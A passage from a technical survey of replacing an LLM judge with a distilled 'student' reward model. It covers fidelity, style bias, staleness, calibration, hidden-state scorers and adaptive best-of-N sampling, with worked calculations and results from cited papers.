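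Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the student saves 99.97 per cent of the computation, but their totals imply a saving of only 97.1 per cent. They give 35.35 exaFLOPs per question for the full system and 1.01 for the student, where an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations. The percentages probably differ because both totals include about 1 exaFLOP for writing the 100 answers. According to the paper, scoring with the student takes 0.57 per cent as much computation as writing the answers, which matches the ratio of the student's 400 million parameters to the writing model's 70 billion. Scoring would then take about 0.006 exaFLOPs with the student and about 34 with the verifiers, a saving of 99.98 per cent. The student therefore removes nearly all the computation for scoring, but about 97 per cent of the total. The totals look too large, since at two operations per parameter and token they imply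 answers of about 70,000 tokens, but this doesn't affect the ratios.

### Testing the student and keeping it up to date

For the questions set aside at the start, the developer runs the search, scores the drafts with both the judge and the student, and counts how often both rank the same draft first. The judge's consistency limits how high this agreement can be. If rewording the judge prompt without changing its meaning leaves the top draft the same only 80 per cent of the time, the developer can hope for at most about 80 per cent agreement between the student and the judge.

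A good result at this stage doesn't guarantee good results in use, because selecting drafts by any imperfect score favours the ones it overrates. Suppose the student wrongly scores drafts with a certain feature above all others, and one draft in 100 has that feature. If the highest-scoring of ten drafts is chosen each time, nearly one chosen answer in ten will have the feature.

The developer should therefore keep sending some of the student's choices back to the judge, along with the drafts they beat, and add the new scores to the training data. In the worked case, judging all the candidates for one answer in 100 increases the average computation per answer by only about a quarter of what a plain answer takes. If this sample shows that the student agrees less with the judge than before, the developer should retrain the student. If the developer changes the judge's prompt, the judge can rescore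 the stored drafts as a start. A new generator writes different drafts, so the developer has to collect new drafts and new scores.

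## What is lost when the small model replaces the judge

A student reward model loses accuracy where it disagrees with a judge that was right, and it also copies many of the judge's mistakes. Fidelity measures only how often the student and the judge disagree. To predict how good the steered answers will be, a developer also needs to know the judge's accuracy and roughly how much the student's errors overlap with the judge's.

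### From fidelity to accuracy

Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each draft and is right 81 per cent of the time, as LLaMA 30B was in the RAIN tests. The student gives the same verdict as the judge 90 per cent of the time. It is right when it agrees with a correct verdict or disagrees with a wrong one. If its disagreements are independent of the judge's errors,

P(student is right) = 0.90 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.748,

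or about 75 per cent. A drop of six points looks small, but selection depends on t − f, the rate at which good drafts pass minus the rate at which bad ones do. If the student agrees with the judge at the same rate a on all drafts, its own difference is (2a − 1)(t − f). With a = 0.9, the student keeps 80 per cent of the judge's ability to separate good drafts from bad, and with a = 0.8 it keeps only 60 per cent.

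Without the assumption of independence, the same two figures are consistent with any student accuracy from 71 to 91 per cent. The upper limit applies if every disagreement corrects an error by the judge, and the lower limit if every disagreement replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one. The student is as accurate as the judge when half of its disagreements fall on the judge's errors, whereas under independence only 19 per cent do. Judge errors that vary by chance from one text to the next move the student's accuracy towards the upper limit, because the student can learn the general tendency and ignore the exceptions. Errors that follow a pattern, such as favouring long answers, move it towards the lower limit, because the student learns the pattern too and so disagrees mostly with verdicts that were right.

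The student's accuracy also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. Suppose the judge now picks the better of two drafts, and a third of the pairs are close. The judge is right on 57 per cent of the close pairs and 93 per cent of the others, and the student agrees with it on 76 and 97 per cent. The overall figures are still 81 and 90 per cent, but the student is now right 78 per cent of the time, because it disagrees mostly on pairs where the judge is often wrong. On the close pairs, however, the student is right only 54 per cent of the time, and most pairs of drafts from one generator are close.

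The calculation also assumes two possible verdicts. When a program picks one of eight drafts and only one is good, a student that disagrees with a wrong choice by the judge usually picks another bad draft. The student's overall accuracy is then about 73 per cent.

### Style instead of substance

RM-Bench gives the clearest measurement of what a student fails to learn, because it separates the content of an answer from its presentation. Each question has a better and a worse answer, and each answer is written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The better answer has the richer style in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the worse answer has the richer style in the hard ones. A scorer that always picked the richer style would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong.

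*RM-Distiller* used GPT-4o as the judge and Qwen2.5-3B as the student. It trained one student on GPT-4o's plain preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, and another with the full method from the previous section, which includes score margins, minimal rewrites and continued training in writing.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.8% | 70.9% | 48.2% |
| 3B student, plain preferences | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% |
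| 3B student, full method | 86.4% | 64.8% | 32.2% |
| The same 3B model, untrained, as judge | 69.6% | 49.4% | 34.3% |

The plain student favoured better-presented answers, which helped it beat its teacher on the easy comparisons but made it fail on the hard ones. When the worse answer was better presented, it chose that answer 86 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also favours style, but the gap between its easy and hard results is 36 points, compared with 78 for the plain student. Distillation therefore made a moderate bias much stronger.

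The untrained 3B model did better than either student on the hard comparisons, but it was at chance on the normal ones, so it could hardly tell good content from bad. Training taught the students something about content and a good deal more about presentation.

The training pairs probably explain much of this. The answers came from four models of different families, and stronger models tend to write longer, more heavily formatted answers, so length and formatting would have predicted GPT-4o's preferences well. A second experiment used answer pairs from an existing preference dataset, keeping only those where GPT-4o agreed with the dataset's labels. With the same loss and the same student, the score on hard comparisons rose from 13.6 to 43.2 per cent. The full method scored 42.0 per cent with those pairs, so it added nothing there. The choice of pairs mattered more than the training method,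 though outside labels had helped to choose them.

When a small reward model is trained on a language model's judgements of its own drafts, the drafts all come from one generator and are similar in style, so there should be fewer shortcuts of this kind for the reward model to learn. The drafts still vary in length and layout, and no experiment in *RM-Distiller* tested this case.

Too little data makes the problem worse. With 1,000 instructions instead of 10,000, the plain student's average fell from 55.9 to 48.1 per cent on RM-Bench and from 70.3 to 50.3 per cent on RewardBench. The full method lost only 1.2 and 3.4 points respectively, presumably because margins and rewrites carry more information per example than a preference alone.

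Even a student with these faults can be useful. The paper used each student separately as the reward for training Llama 3 8B. Under the best of three training algorithms, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.86 per cent to 18.25 with the plain student and 20.52 with the improved one, so the plain student provided most of the gain. But GPT-4o both taught the students and graded this test, so the figures mainly show that the trained model learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates more highly.

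### Unfamiliar texts

A student model learns the judge's verdicts on one collection of texts, and high accuracy there is little evidence of high accuracy on others. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of scorer from Llama-3.1-8B on comparisons of solutions in mathematics, code and logic. They used the preference labels that came with the data instead of self-judgements. All the scorers were the same size, so model size can't explain a difference between them.

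| Scorer | New pairs of the same kind | RewardBench, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, reasons first | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | about 94% | below 50% |
| Trained judge, reasons first | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The ordinary reward model was the best of the three on familiar pairs but did worse than chance on another collection of reasoning questions. A developer who tested it only on held-out training data would have seen it outperform the mediocre judge it replaced and missed this failure. The trained judge kept its ability because it still wrote out its reasoning. Mahan and colleagues had trained it on its own explanations, favouring those that led to right verdicts over those that led to wrong ones. Both judges' results come from a majority vote over 32 explanations, which takes far more computation than a single score.

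In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with newer models. They trained Gemma 2 9B to predict human ratings of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. They measured the correlation between the model's ranking and the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A version that output only a rating reached 0.25, well below the 0.44 of its teacher, the large model GPT-OSS-120B. A version that first wrote short comments on accuracy, coherence and coverage, as the teacher had taught it to, reached 0.48. In a task about attempts to extract harmful instructions, where the test texts resembled the training texts, the rating-only version reached 0.67, slightly above the teacher's 0.64 and below the 0.71 of the version with comments.

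Texts can also become unfamiliar to the reward model while it is in use. In RLAIF, the reward model learns from answers by the initial generator. Reinforcement learning then changes the generator, and its answers look less and less like the reward model's training data. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Their alternative, direct-RLAIF, skips the reward model and has the judge rate every answer during training.

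One experiment on summarisation compared training with a distilled reward model to training directly on the judge's scores, a method called direct-RLAIF. The smallest PaLM 2 model was the judge in both cases. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68 per cent of the time with the distilled reward model and 74 per cent of the time with direct scores. When people saw summaries from both methods side by side, they chose the one from direct-RLAIF 60 per cent of the time. The distilled reward model started from a PaLM 2 model of the same size as the judge, so the loss did not come from using a smaller model.

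Lee and colleagues suggest both staleness and distillation as causes, but they didn't test them separately. The format also differed, because the direct judge gave ratings from 1 to 10 while the reward model learned from comparisons. The 60 per cent is therefore the combined effect of replacing the judge, and staleness accounts for an unknown part of it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more severe failure with agents in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*. They had a model label each of its own steps in a task as positive, neutral or negative, with a short reason. The label guided the next action and also served as a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1 during training. This worked well when one model learned to act and to judge at the same time. They also tried distilling Qwen3-32B's judgements into Qwen3-1.7B before the agent's training, using a fixed collection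 of attempts. The smaller model improved on that collection, but using it as a reward made later training unstable, and using it only for guidance brought no lasting gain. They attribute this to the mismatch between the fixed attempts and the agent's changing behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues found that a judge gets worse when it changes along with the generator. The agents may have avoided this because, unlike models in self-rewarding training, they also received a reward from the environment for completing the task, which could correct bad judgements.

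When the generator's weights are frozen, training doesn't change its drafts, so staleness should be a smaller problem for steering than for reinforcement learning. The reward model still goes stale when the developer upgrades the generator, users start asking other kinds of questions, or the search samples more candidates and so selects rarer texts.

### Reasoning before the score

The experiments by Mahan and Ghari suggest that a student holds up better if it writes out its reasons before scoring. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much this helps when a generator trains hard against the student. Their generator, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert with little time, writing a detailed critique of each story and then a score out of 100. The student, another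 copy of Qwen3-8B, learned to imitate the expert and supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. Every few hundred steps, the expert graded fresh stories and the student trained on those too.

Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points, and Ye and Benton express each result as a share of that gain. Training with an untrained Qwen3-8B as the grader recovered 8 per cent before the expert's scores began to fall. A student that learned to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores recovered the whole gain when the expert graded 20,000 stories at the start and 10,000 more at each update. With 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 at each update, it recovered about 80 per cent, or roughly 31 points. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments, students trained on full critiques recovered the whole gain even with the smaller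 amount of data.

Another student was trained on as many graded stories as the most successful one, but learned only the scores. The generator began to over-optimise against it within 200 steps of every update, whereas the student trained on full critiques had lasted 800 steps between updates. Each update restored the score-only student's agreement with the expert on the current stories, but that agreement soon collapsed as the stories changed.

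Most of the useful information seems to be in the written comments. In one test, the student saw the expert's comments on a story without the score, wrote its own assessment, and then trained on assessments that didn't mention it had seen the comments. This worked as well as training on the same amount of data with full critiques and scores.

But the two students differed in two ways. The score-only student learned from less information, and it output a number immediately, whereas the other student wrote a critique each time it graded. Either difference could explain why the critique-writing student was more robust. Ye and Benton tested the score-only student only on stories and ran each method only once or twice. The teacher was also much stronger than the student, while in self-judgement the teacher is the generator itself.

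The exact number of steps matters little for steering at decoding time, because reinforcement learning can make a generator write texts it would almost never have written before, whereas best-of-4 returns one of four ordinary drafts. A score-only student may be adequate for best-of-4. The warning applies to larger N and to searches over many short segments, where the selected texts differ more from those the student learned on.

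A student that reasons can still save computation. In the earlier example, with eight segments and four candidates for each, a student one eighth the size of the generator brought the total to about 8 times the computation of a plain answer. If that student writes 300 tokens of reasoning for each of the 32 candidates, the total rises to about 11 times. The wait grows by a larger factor than the computation, because each of the eight rounds now includes 300 tokens that the student must write one after another.

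The student's accuracy also depends on whose reasoning it learns from. When Mahan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on explanations that GPT-4 had written for the correct verdicts, it scored 62.6 per cent on familiar comparisons and 70.5 per cent on RewardBench. When they trained it on explanations it had written itself, it scored 68.6 and 77.3 per cent. Training it first on GPT-4's explanations and then for two more rounds on its own gave 71.7 and 78.3 per cent. They attribute the weaker result from GPT-4's explanations alone to GPT-4's reasoning being unlike anything the smaller model would write, so that on new questions the model produces reasoning it wasn't trained on. This favours self-judgement when the student is closely related to the generator, but a much smaller student may learn less well from the generator's reasoning.

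Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, avoid the problem by having the student write every critique. The teacher reads it and supplies a signal for each token,

signal = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of .6 and the student gave it .2, the signal is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it .1 and the student gave it .5, the signal is −1.61 and training makes the token less likely. The student is therefore corrected where its own reasoning goes wrong. Su and colleagues trained three teachers on labelled comparisons in mathematics, code and safety, and combined them in one student with 7 billion parameters, the same size as each teacher. Averaged over twelve tests, the untrained model scored 65.5 per cent, the teachers 79.1 per cent in their own fields, and the student 79.5 per cent.

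That transfer loses almost nothing, but it combines several judges without making any of them smaller. The student's verdicts also averaged 4,395 tokens, eleven times the length of the 400-token answer in the worked case, so the student would be far too slow to score every segment.

### The standard, the reasons and the doubt

Accuracy doesn't measure some of the losses. A judge's standard is written in its prompt, where anyone can read and change it, but a student's standard is spread over its weights. Su and colleagues deliberately transferred the standard this way in one version of their method. They showed the teachers written criteria, such as checking for both harmful assistance and needless refusals, but showed the student only the answers to compare. The student's accuracy rose by 1.7 points, so it had absorbed at least part of the criteria. But a developer who later wants to relax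 the rule on refusals can't do so by deleting a sentence from the student.

A student trained on one standard applies it to every customer, so it also lacks the judge's ability to apply a different standard for each customer when the prompt is changed. A student that takes the standard as input along with the draft might avoid this, if its training data covered many standards.

Editing a prompt also has limits. Ye and Benton also tried giving the untrained grader written scoring guides, which they revised during training. This recovered at most about 35 per cent of the possible gain. Revisions after the first helped little, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the guides did no better than the basic prompt. A judge prompt can probably convey "write for eight-year-olds", but what makes a story good is harder to put into instructions.

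A judge that explains its verdicts also lets a developer find out what went wrong. In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose the longer list, and its explanation cited the extra detail. A developer who reads that explanation can see that the judge ignored the word "two" and can add a line to the prompt. If a student scored the longer list higher, the developer would have to guess why.

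The developer can still ask the original judge to explain the student's choice, but the judge would give its own reasons for preferring that draft, which may be unrelated to why the student chose it. Less is lost if the judge only ever answered with one letter, because an explanation written afterwards might not describe how it reached the verdict.

Student models that write explanations also need checking. Ghari and colleagues had another model decide whether each explanation was specific and relevant, and it accepted 98.2 per cent of those about summaries. After they replaced some of the comments with generic filler, it still accepted 68.0 per cent for summaries and 84.6 per cent for book recommendations, so an explanation can evidently pass this check while containing little information.

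The last loss is a usable signal of doubt. A judge that gives two drafts .52 and .48 is practically undecided, and the program can respond by sampling more drafts or passing the question to a person. A small model trained on soft labels can learn to reproduce this doubt on texts like those in its training data, but on unfamiliar texts its score doesn't show when it is guessing.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that score unfinished mathematics solutions. They had the generator complete each unfinished solution many times and compared the score with the share of completions that were correct. For a 7-billion-parameter generator trained to reason, the average difference was 0.11 on MATH-500 but 0.51 on the harder AIME problems, and most of the errors were too optimistic. Part of the reason is that these reward models have no information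 about which generator will finish the solution, and a weak one fails more often. The reward models were existing ones that hadn't been trained on a self-judge's scores. A student trained on one generator's drafts avoids the problem of not knowing the generator, but it can still be overconfident on harder questions.

Such overconfidence does harm when the score decides how many drafts to write. If each draft is correct with probability p, the number needed to have at least one correct draft with probability C is

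N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

For a 99 per cent chance of at least one correct draft, the program needs 7 drafts if each has a 0.5 chance of being correct, but only 2 if each has a 0.9 chance. If the reward model's estimate is 0.9 but the true chance is 0.2, two drafts will include a correct one just 36 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues observed the same failure with Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500. Writing a fixed 64 drafts per question and choosing the best gave the right answer 47.6 per cent of the time. When the original scores set the number of drafts, the program wrote about one per question and got 22.8 per cent right. After recalibration, it wrote 64 per cent as many drafts as the fixed method and got 46.2 per cent right.

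The recalibration used 500 problems with known answers to retrain the reward model's output layer to give cautious, middle and optimistic estimates of p. The judge's scores can't replace those answers when calibrating a small model trained on self-judgements, because the model would then only estimate how likely the judge is to approve.

### What the student inherits and what it improves

More data from the same judge removes random errors but not systematic ones. If the judge wrongly favours texts that say the fridge dries bread out, a student trained on 160,000 scored texts will reliably learn the same error. It will also learn any preference for long answers and any self-preference that favours the generator's most typical phrasing.

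The RM-Bench figures show that a bias can also grow when a small model learns from the judge. *RM-Distiller* found the same on EvalBiasBench, a set of comparisons built to expose judges' common biases, where the plain student of GPT-4o scored 30.0 per cent and the improved one 57.5 per cent. Lee and colleagues warn, though they did not measure the effect, that training on a model's preferences may pass on and amplify its social biases. They recommend trained human experts for medicine, law and employment.

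Some biases do disappear. A student that scores one text at a time has no position bias of its own, and it doesn't inherit the judge's if the training labels average the judge's results over both orders of each pair. It also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a judge that samples its reasoning can give it different scores. In Ye and Benton's experiments, Claude Opus 4.1's scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

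A student can become more accurate than its labels because training can average out the judge's random errors. Suppose that on one type of close pair the judge picks the better draft only 60 per cent of the time, and that its errors follow no pattern. Over 1,000 such pairs, the judge's preference for the better draft is clear, and a student that recognises the type could learn to pick the better draft every time. It would agree with the judge on only 60 per cent of those pairs, so a developer who looked only at fidelity would reject it.

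Lee and colleagues' results fit this account. Their largest labeller agreed with human preferences on 78.0 per cent of summaries, and their smallest on 62.7 per cent. Yet people preferred the summaries of the generator trained using the largest labeller to those of the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the smallest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the smallest labeller's inaccuracy was probably noise that the reward model averaged out.

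Several students have matched or beaten their teachers, usually with extra help. Ghari and colleagues' model had learned from human ratings that its teacher did not have. In *RM-OPD*, the teachers used written criteria. If the reported 79.5 per cent includes the 1.7 points from those criteria, the student would have scored about 77.8 without them, slightly below its teachers. On IFBench, which tests whether a scorer detects violated instructions, *RM-Distiller*'s improved student scored 57.9 per cent and GPT-4o scored 50.8. The plain student, trained only on GPT-4o's verdicts, scored 50.2. If every item is a choice between two answers, GPT-4o did hardly better than chance, so a student could beat it without being a good scorer.

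Specialisation is a more dependable advantage. Trained on 10,000 Arabic instructions with Qwen3-14B as the teacher, *RM-Distiller*'s 3B student reached 85.4 per cent on Arabic comparisons. The best general-purpose reward models in the test, with about 8 billion parameters and 70,000 or more training examples, reached 83.2 per cent. A student used for steering is also specialised, since it scores only one generator's drafts on one range of questions.

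### Testing the replacement

A single figure for agreement between the small model and the judge hides most of these losses, so the developer should first use the judge's stored probabilities to split it by difficulty. One group contains pairs where the judge gave the winner less than 60 per cent, the second those from 60 to 80, and the third the rest. The first group, which contains the closest pairs, matters most for steering. With about 200 pairs per group, each figure has a margin of error of about six points.

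A developer can detect a preference for style in the student with a homemade version of RM-Bench. The developer takes pairs of drafts that a person has labelled good and bad, has the generator write a short and a long version of each without changing the content, and checks a few of the rewrites by hand. The student then compares short good drafts with long bad ones, and long good drafts with short bad ones. If it does much worse than the judge when the good draft is the short one, it has learned to reward length, and the training data need more pairs that differ only in content.

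Next, the developer runs the search using the student to pick the draft, then has the judge score all the candidates. Suppose the judge's average score is 7.0 for a random draft, 7.9 for the judge's own pick and 7.6 for the student's. By the judge's standard, the student has kept 0.6 of the 0.9-point gain, or two thirds. The developer can repeat this at the largest N the program will use to see whether the share falls as the selected texts become more unusual.

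Ye and Benton used a correlation for the same purpose. They subtracted each question's average from the scores, correlated the student's scores with the expert's within each question, and averaged the correlations over questions. They needed about 1,000 scored texts for a clear figure, for example 16 drafts for each of 60 questions. Students with a higher correlation generally lasted longer, and the correlation fell during over-optimisation. But in some later rounds it was still positive when the expert's scores were already falling. The correlation will also be lower among drafts that have already survived a selection, because they are closer in quality, so the developer should compare it with the correlation between two wordings of the judge prompt on the same drafts.

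The earlier tests can't detect a mistake that the student shares with the judge, so the last test needs external labels. The developer can plot the student's accuracy curve from the same labelled drafts used for the judge's, 16 for each of 30 questions. If the judge's accuracy rises up to N = 16 but the student's peaks at N = 4, the student should choose among only four drafts. To test larger values of N, the developer can run the search at N = 16, 64 and 256 and have people label only the winning answers. Using the same 100 questions each time takes 300 labels and makes a decline easier to see than using different questions would.

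The developer should be careful about spending the saved computation on more drafts. In the worked case, a judge with cached text took 28 times the computation of a plain answer. For the same computation, a student with its own cache could score about 24 candidates per segment instead of four. By the best-of-N formula, this would move an eight-segment answer up to 18 nats from the generator's ordinary output instead of 5. The student, which is less accurate than the judge, would then be under much greater selection pressure than the judge was, and only the labelled curve can show whether its scores remain reliable.

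## Cheaper alternatives to a separate reward model, and how to choose

A separate student processes every draft from the beginning, even though the generator already processed the same text while writing it. A developer can avoid this duplication by reading a score from the generator's computation. Other options are to keep the full judge but call it less often, or to train the generator to write the kind of answer the search would have picked.

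### Reading the score from the generator

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is right. A linear classifier could tell right from wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B about 80 per cent of the time, whichever layer it used. Guessing would be correct about 50 per cent of the time, because the model solves roughly half of such problems.

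Their method, SWIFT, joins the hidden states of all layers into one long list for each token t. From that list it computes two weighted sums, a reward r_t and a gate g_t, and squeezes the gate to between 0 and 1. The score of the answer is

R = Σ g_t·r_t / Σ g_t.

Suppose three tokens have rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0 and gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The score is 1.66, whereas a plain average would be 0.87. The gates let a few important tokens, such as the figures in a result, count more than the tokens around them.

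For Llama-3.1-8B, the two sums need about 270,000 parameters, so scoring a token takes about one thirty-thousandth as much computation as generating it. The program can update the sums as each token appears, so the score is ready as soon as the answer ends.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on eight answers to each of 6,000 questions, labelled right or wrong. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B got 47.2 per cent with one answer and 62.6 per cent when SWIFT picked from 64. Of six existing reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the best reached 53.4 per cent, and a reward model they fine-tuned on SWIFT's training answers reached 50.2. SWIFT's advantage nearly disappeared on the easier GSM8K, where it averaged 89.0 per cent against 88.4 for the fine-tuned model. They did not include majority voting in their main tables.

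Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language Ranker*, used even less of the computation. Their scorer has under half a million parameters and reads one layer, about 60 per cent of the way up, at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. When it picked from ten Llama-3.1-8B answers to each MATH problem, 46.3 per cent of its picks were right, compared with 45.1 per cent for a reward model built from the whole 8B model. On a programming dataset, training took 44 seconds on one A100 chip instead of 24 minutes. The first answer was right 25.1 per cent of the time, far below the 47.2 per cent that Guo and colleagues measured for the same model. The test counted answers in an unreadable format as wrong, so part of the gain may come from picking readable answers.

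Both scorers learned from external labels. A developer could instead train them on self-judgements, using the judge's probability as a soft label, but neither paper tests this. Each scorer works with only one generator and needs access to that generator's hidden states. SWIFT also has a version that reads only the logits, which some companies expose. On MATH, this version averaged 52.8 per cent over three generators, compared with 57.5 per cent for the full version.

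### Training the generator to report a score

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, trained a model to put its verdict into the probability of a single token. They chose a token that the model never uses in ordinary text and computed, at the end of the answer,

score = β·[log π(token | question, answer) − c].

Here c is the token's usual log-probability before training, about −23 for Qwen2.5-7B, and β is 0.1. A log-probability of −23 gives a score of 0, and −13 gives a score of 1. Even at −13, the token's probability is only about two in a million, so the signal barely affects what the model writes. Computing the score takes at most one extra token per answer.

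The model learned this during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. The training loss included the squared difference between the score and the correct verdict, 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues measured the verdicts with the harmonic mean of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones, which is zero for a judge that accepts everything. Across five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B reached 79.6 per cent on this measure, compared with 49.2 per cent for a version trained without the extra loss term and prompted for a verdict. The two versions solved nearly the same share of problems, 42.7 and 41.8 per cent respectively.

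With another 7B generator, the last-token score reached 77.6 per cent, compared with 76.8 for a 72B reward model on the same answers and 78.9 for a separate 7B reward model trained for this generator. The main advantage of the last-token score over the separate 7B model is therefore that it avoids the computation of running a second model. The method needs an answer key and changes the generator's weights. Replacing the key with self-judgements would bring back the risks of self-rewarding training.

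Open-ended text has no answer key. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how GPT-5.4 would rate their answers on five qualities, each from 0 to 9. Their cycle has two steps:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for a good answer and for an accurate prediction of its ratings.
2. The program replaces the predictions in the collected texts with GPT-5.4's actual ratings and fine-tunes the model on those digits only, leaving the answer text out of the loss.

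After 15 cycles on 160 prompts, Qwen3-4B's agreement with GPT-5.4 rose from 0.632 to 0.731 on held-out questions. Agreement is calculated as (1 − average error/9)², so the average error fell from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.675 with about 5,000 prompts. Qwen3-4B's agreement also rose with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which played no part in the training.

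This suggests that a small model can learn to judge open-ended answers much better from little data, although the labels came from a stronger model and each result comes from one training run. The study did not test whether the predictions identify the best of several drafts. A model could improve its predictions by learning which questions it answers badly, which wouldn't help it rank drafts for the same question.

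### Looking ahead while writing

Looking ahead also becomes practical when scoring each token takes almost no extra compute. In *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025) added a second, narrow channel to every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and called the result a Reward Transformer. The original channel still predicts the next token, while the new channel, which has 35.7 million parameters (less than half a per cent of the model), predicts how good the finished answer will be. A scoring head attached only to the top layer predicted quality less well, even with more parameters.

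The program writes k continuations of n tokens each, then k continuations of each of those, until it reaches depth d. This produces N = k^d branches. It finds the branch with the highest predicted reward, keeps that branch's first n tokens and repeats the search from there.

The program can write all the segments at one depth at the same time, because none of them depends on another. It therefore waits for d rounds of writing, and since N = k^d, d equals log N / log k. The number of segments it writes is

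k + k² + … + k^d = (N − 1)·k/(k − 1),

which grows in proportion to N. With k = 4 and d = 3 there are 64 branches, and the program waits for 3 rounds but writes 84 segments for each one it keeps. Going to 256 branches adds only one round to the wait but makes the computation about four times as large. If the program reuses the part of the tree below the segment it kept, later steps need only one new round, but with 64 branches it still has to write 64 new segments each time.

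For the wait to be short, the chip must also be able to write 64 texts about as fast as one. In timings by Montgomery and colleagues, 32 solutions already took five times as long as one.

Zhang and colleagues tested a small search with k = 2, d = 2 and segments of 10 tokens. Its answers beat greedy decoding 79.7 per cent of the time, with ties counting as half. The same outside reward model had labelled the training pairs and graded the test, so this win rate partly measures how well the channel imitates that reward model. They compared the search only with methods fast enough to show text as it is written, which excludes best-of-N. Deeper searches did better. Wider ones could do worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in the predicted rewards.

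### Stopping early

Some questions need only one draft. In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024) appended a question asking Llama 3.1 8B whether it would do better if it started over, and used the probability of "No" as the score. A reward model can't easily predict whether another attempt would be better, because a draft it scores as mediocre may be the best this generator can do on a hard question.

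The model was fine-tuned on pairs of its own answers, labelled by an outside reward model. An answer that won or tied was labelled "No", meaning that another attempt would not do better. About 40 per cent of pairs were ties, which show that another attempt is unlikely to help.

The program writes one draft, then batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8 more, and stops once a draft passes a threshold. On GSM8K, one random sample was right 84.2 per cent of the time and the best of 16 was right 91.0 per cent. The program reached 90.8 per cent with an average of 3.7 samples and 89.2 per cent with an average of 1.2. The last result is probably due partly to temperature, because most questions got only the first draft, which the program wrote at temperature zero. Such drafts tend to be more accurate than random samples.

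The same prediction works on unfinished drafts. Manvi and colleagues started 16 drafts, dropped the worst three quarters after 128 tokens and finished the rest. This cut the tokens per question from 7,259 to 3,220, while the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval fell only from 33.8 to 33.2 per cent. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly abandons reasoning attempts that score below a threshold. A higher threshold saves more computation but abandons more attempts that would have succeeded.

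Later work treats stopping as a comparison of expected gain with cost. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) uses a classic problem in which each draft is a box that costs something to open. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, include the user's waiting time in the cost. Let u be the share of the generator's possible answers that the best draft so far outscores. By the same reasoning as for best-of-N, N more drafts raise u by an average of

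(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N + 1).

Four more drafts add 6.6 percentage points on average if the best draft so far beats 80 per cent of possible answers, but only 0.5 if it beats 95 per cent. The exact percentage is unknown, so Jacobson and colleagues estimate it from the first batch and from data on other questions. They allow at most two batches, because drawing drafts one at a time would keep users waiting too long, and they require a larger expected gain before drawing the second if the first was slow. In simulations this method matched the reward of best-of-N with a lower combined penalty for drafts and waiting.

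The savings can also be small. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the adaptive method used 7.1 to 7.9 of a possible eight samples in three reported settings, a saving of 1 to 11 per cent. Picking the best of three or five samples was often worse than taking a single one, so developers should check that the scorer helps at all before tuning the number of samples.

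### Reasoning and referral only in doubtful cases

A judge can save computation by reasoning only about difficult cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called E-GRM, in which the model first gives five short answers with different sampling settings. If at least four agree, the program accepts that answer. Otherwise the model writes several chains of reasoning, and a small trained scorer picks the best.

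On MATH, 58 per cent of the questions needed no reasoning. Computation fell from 23.4 to 15.7 TFLOP and time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, both by about a third. Accuracy was 78.4 per cent, compared with 75.2 when the model always reasoned. If a judge answers with one letter and the program can read the probabilities, it doesn't need to sample five times. It could ask for reasoning only when the letter's probability is between, say, .2 and .8. Neither sampling nor reading the probabilities detects a judge that is confidently wrong.

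A cascade applies the same idea to two models. A small scorer handles most choices and refers the doubtful ones to the full judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined an 8B reward model with the much larger DeepSeek-R1:

| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
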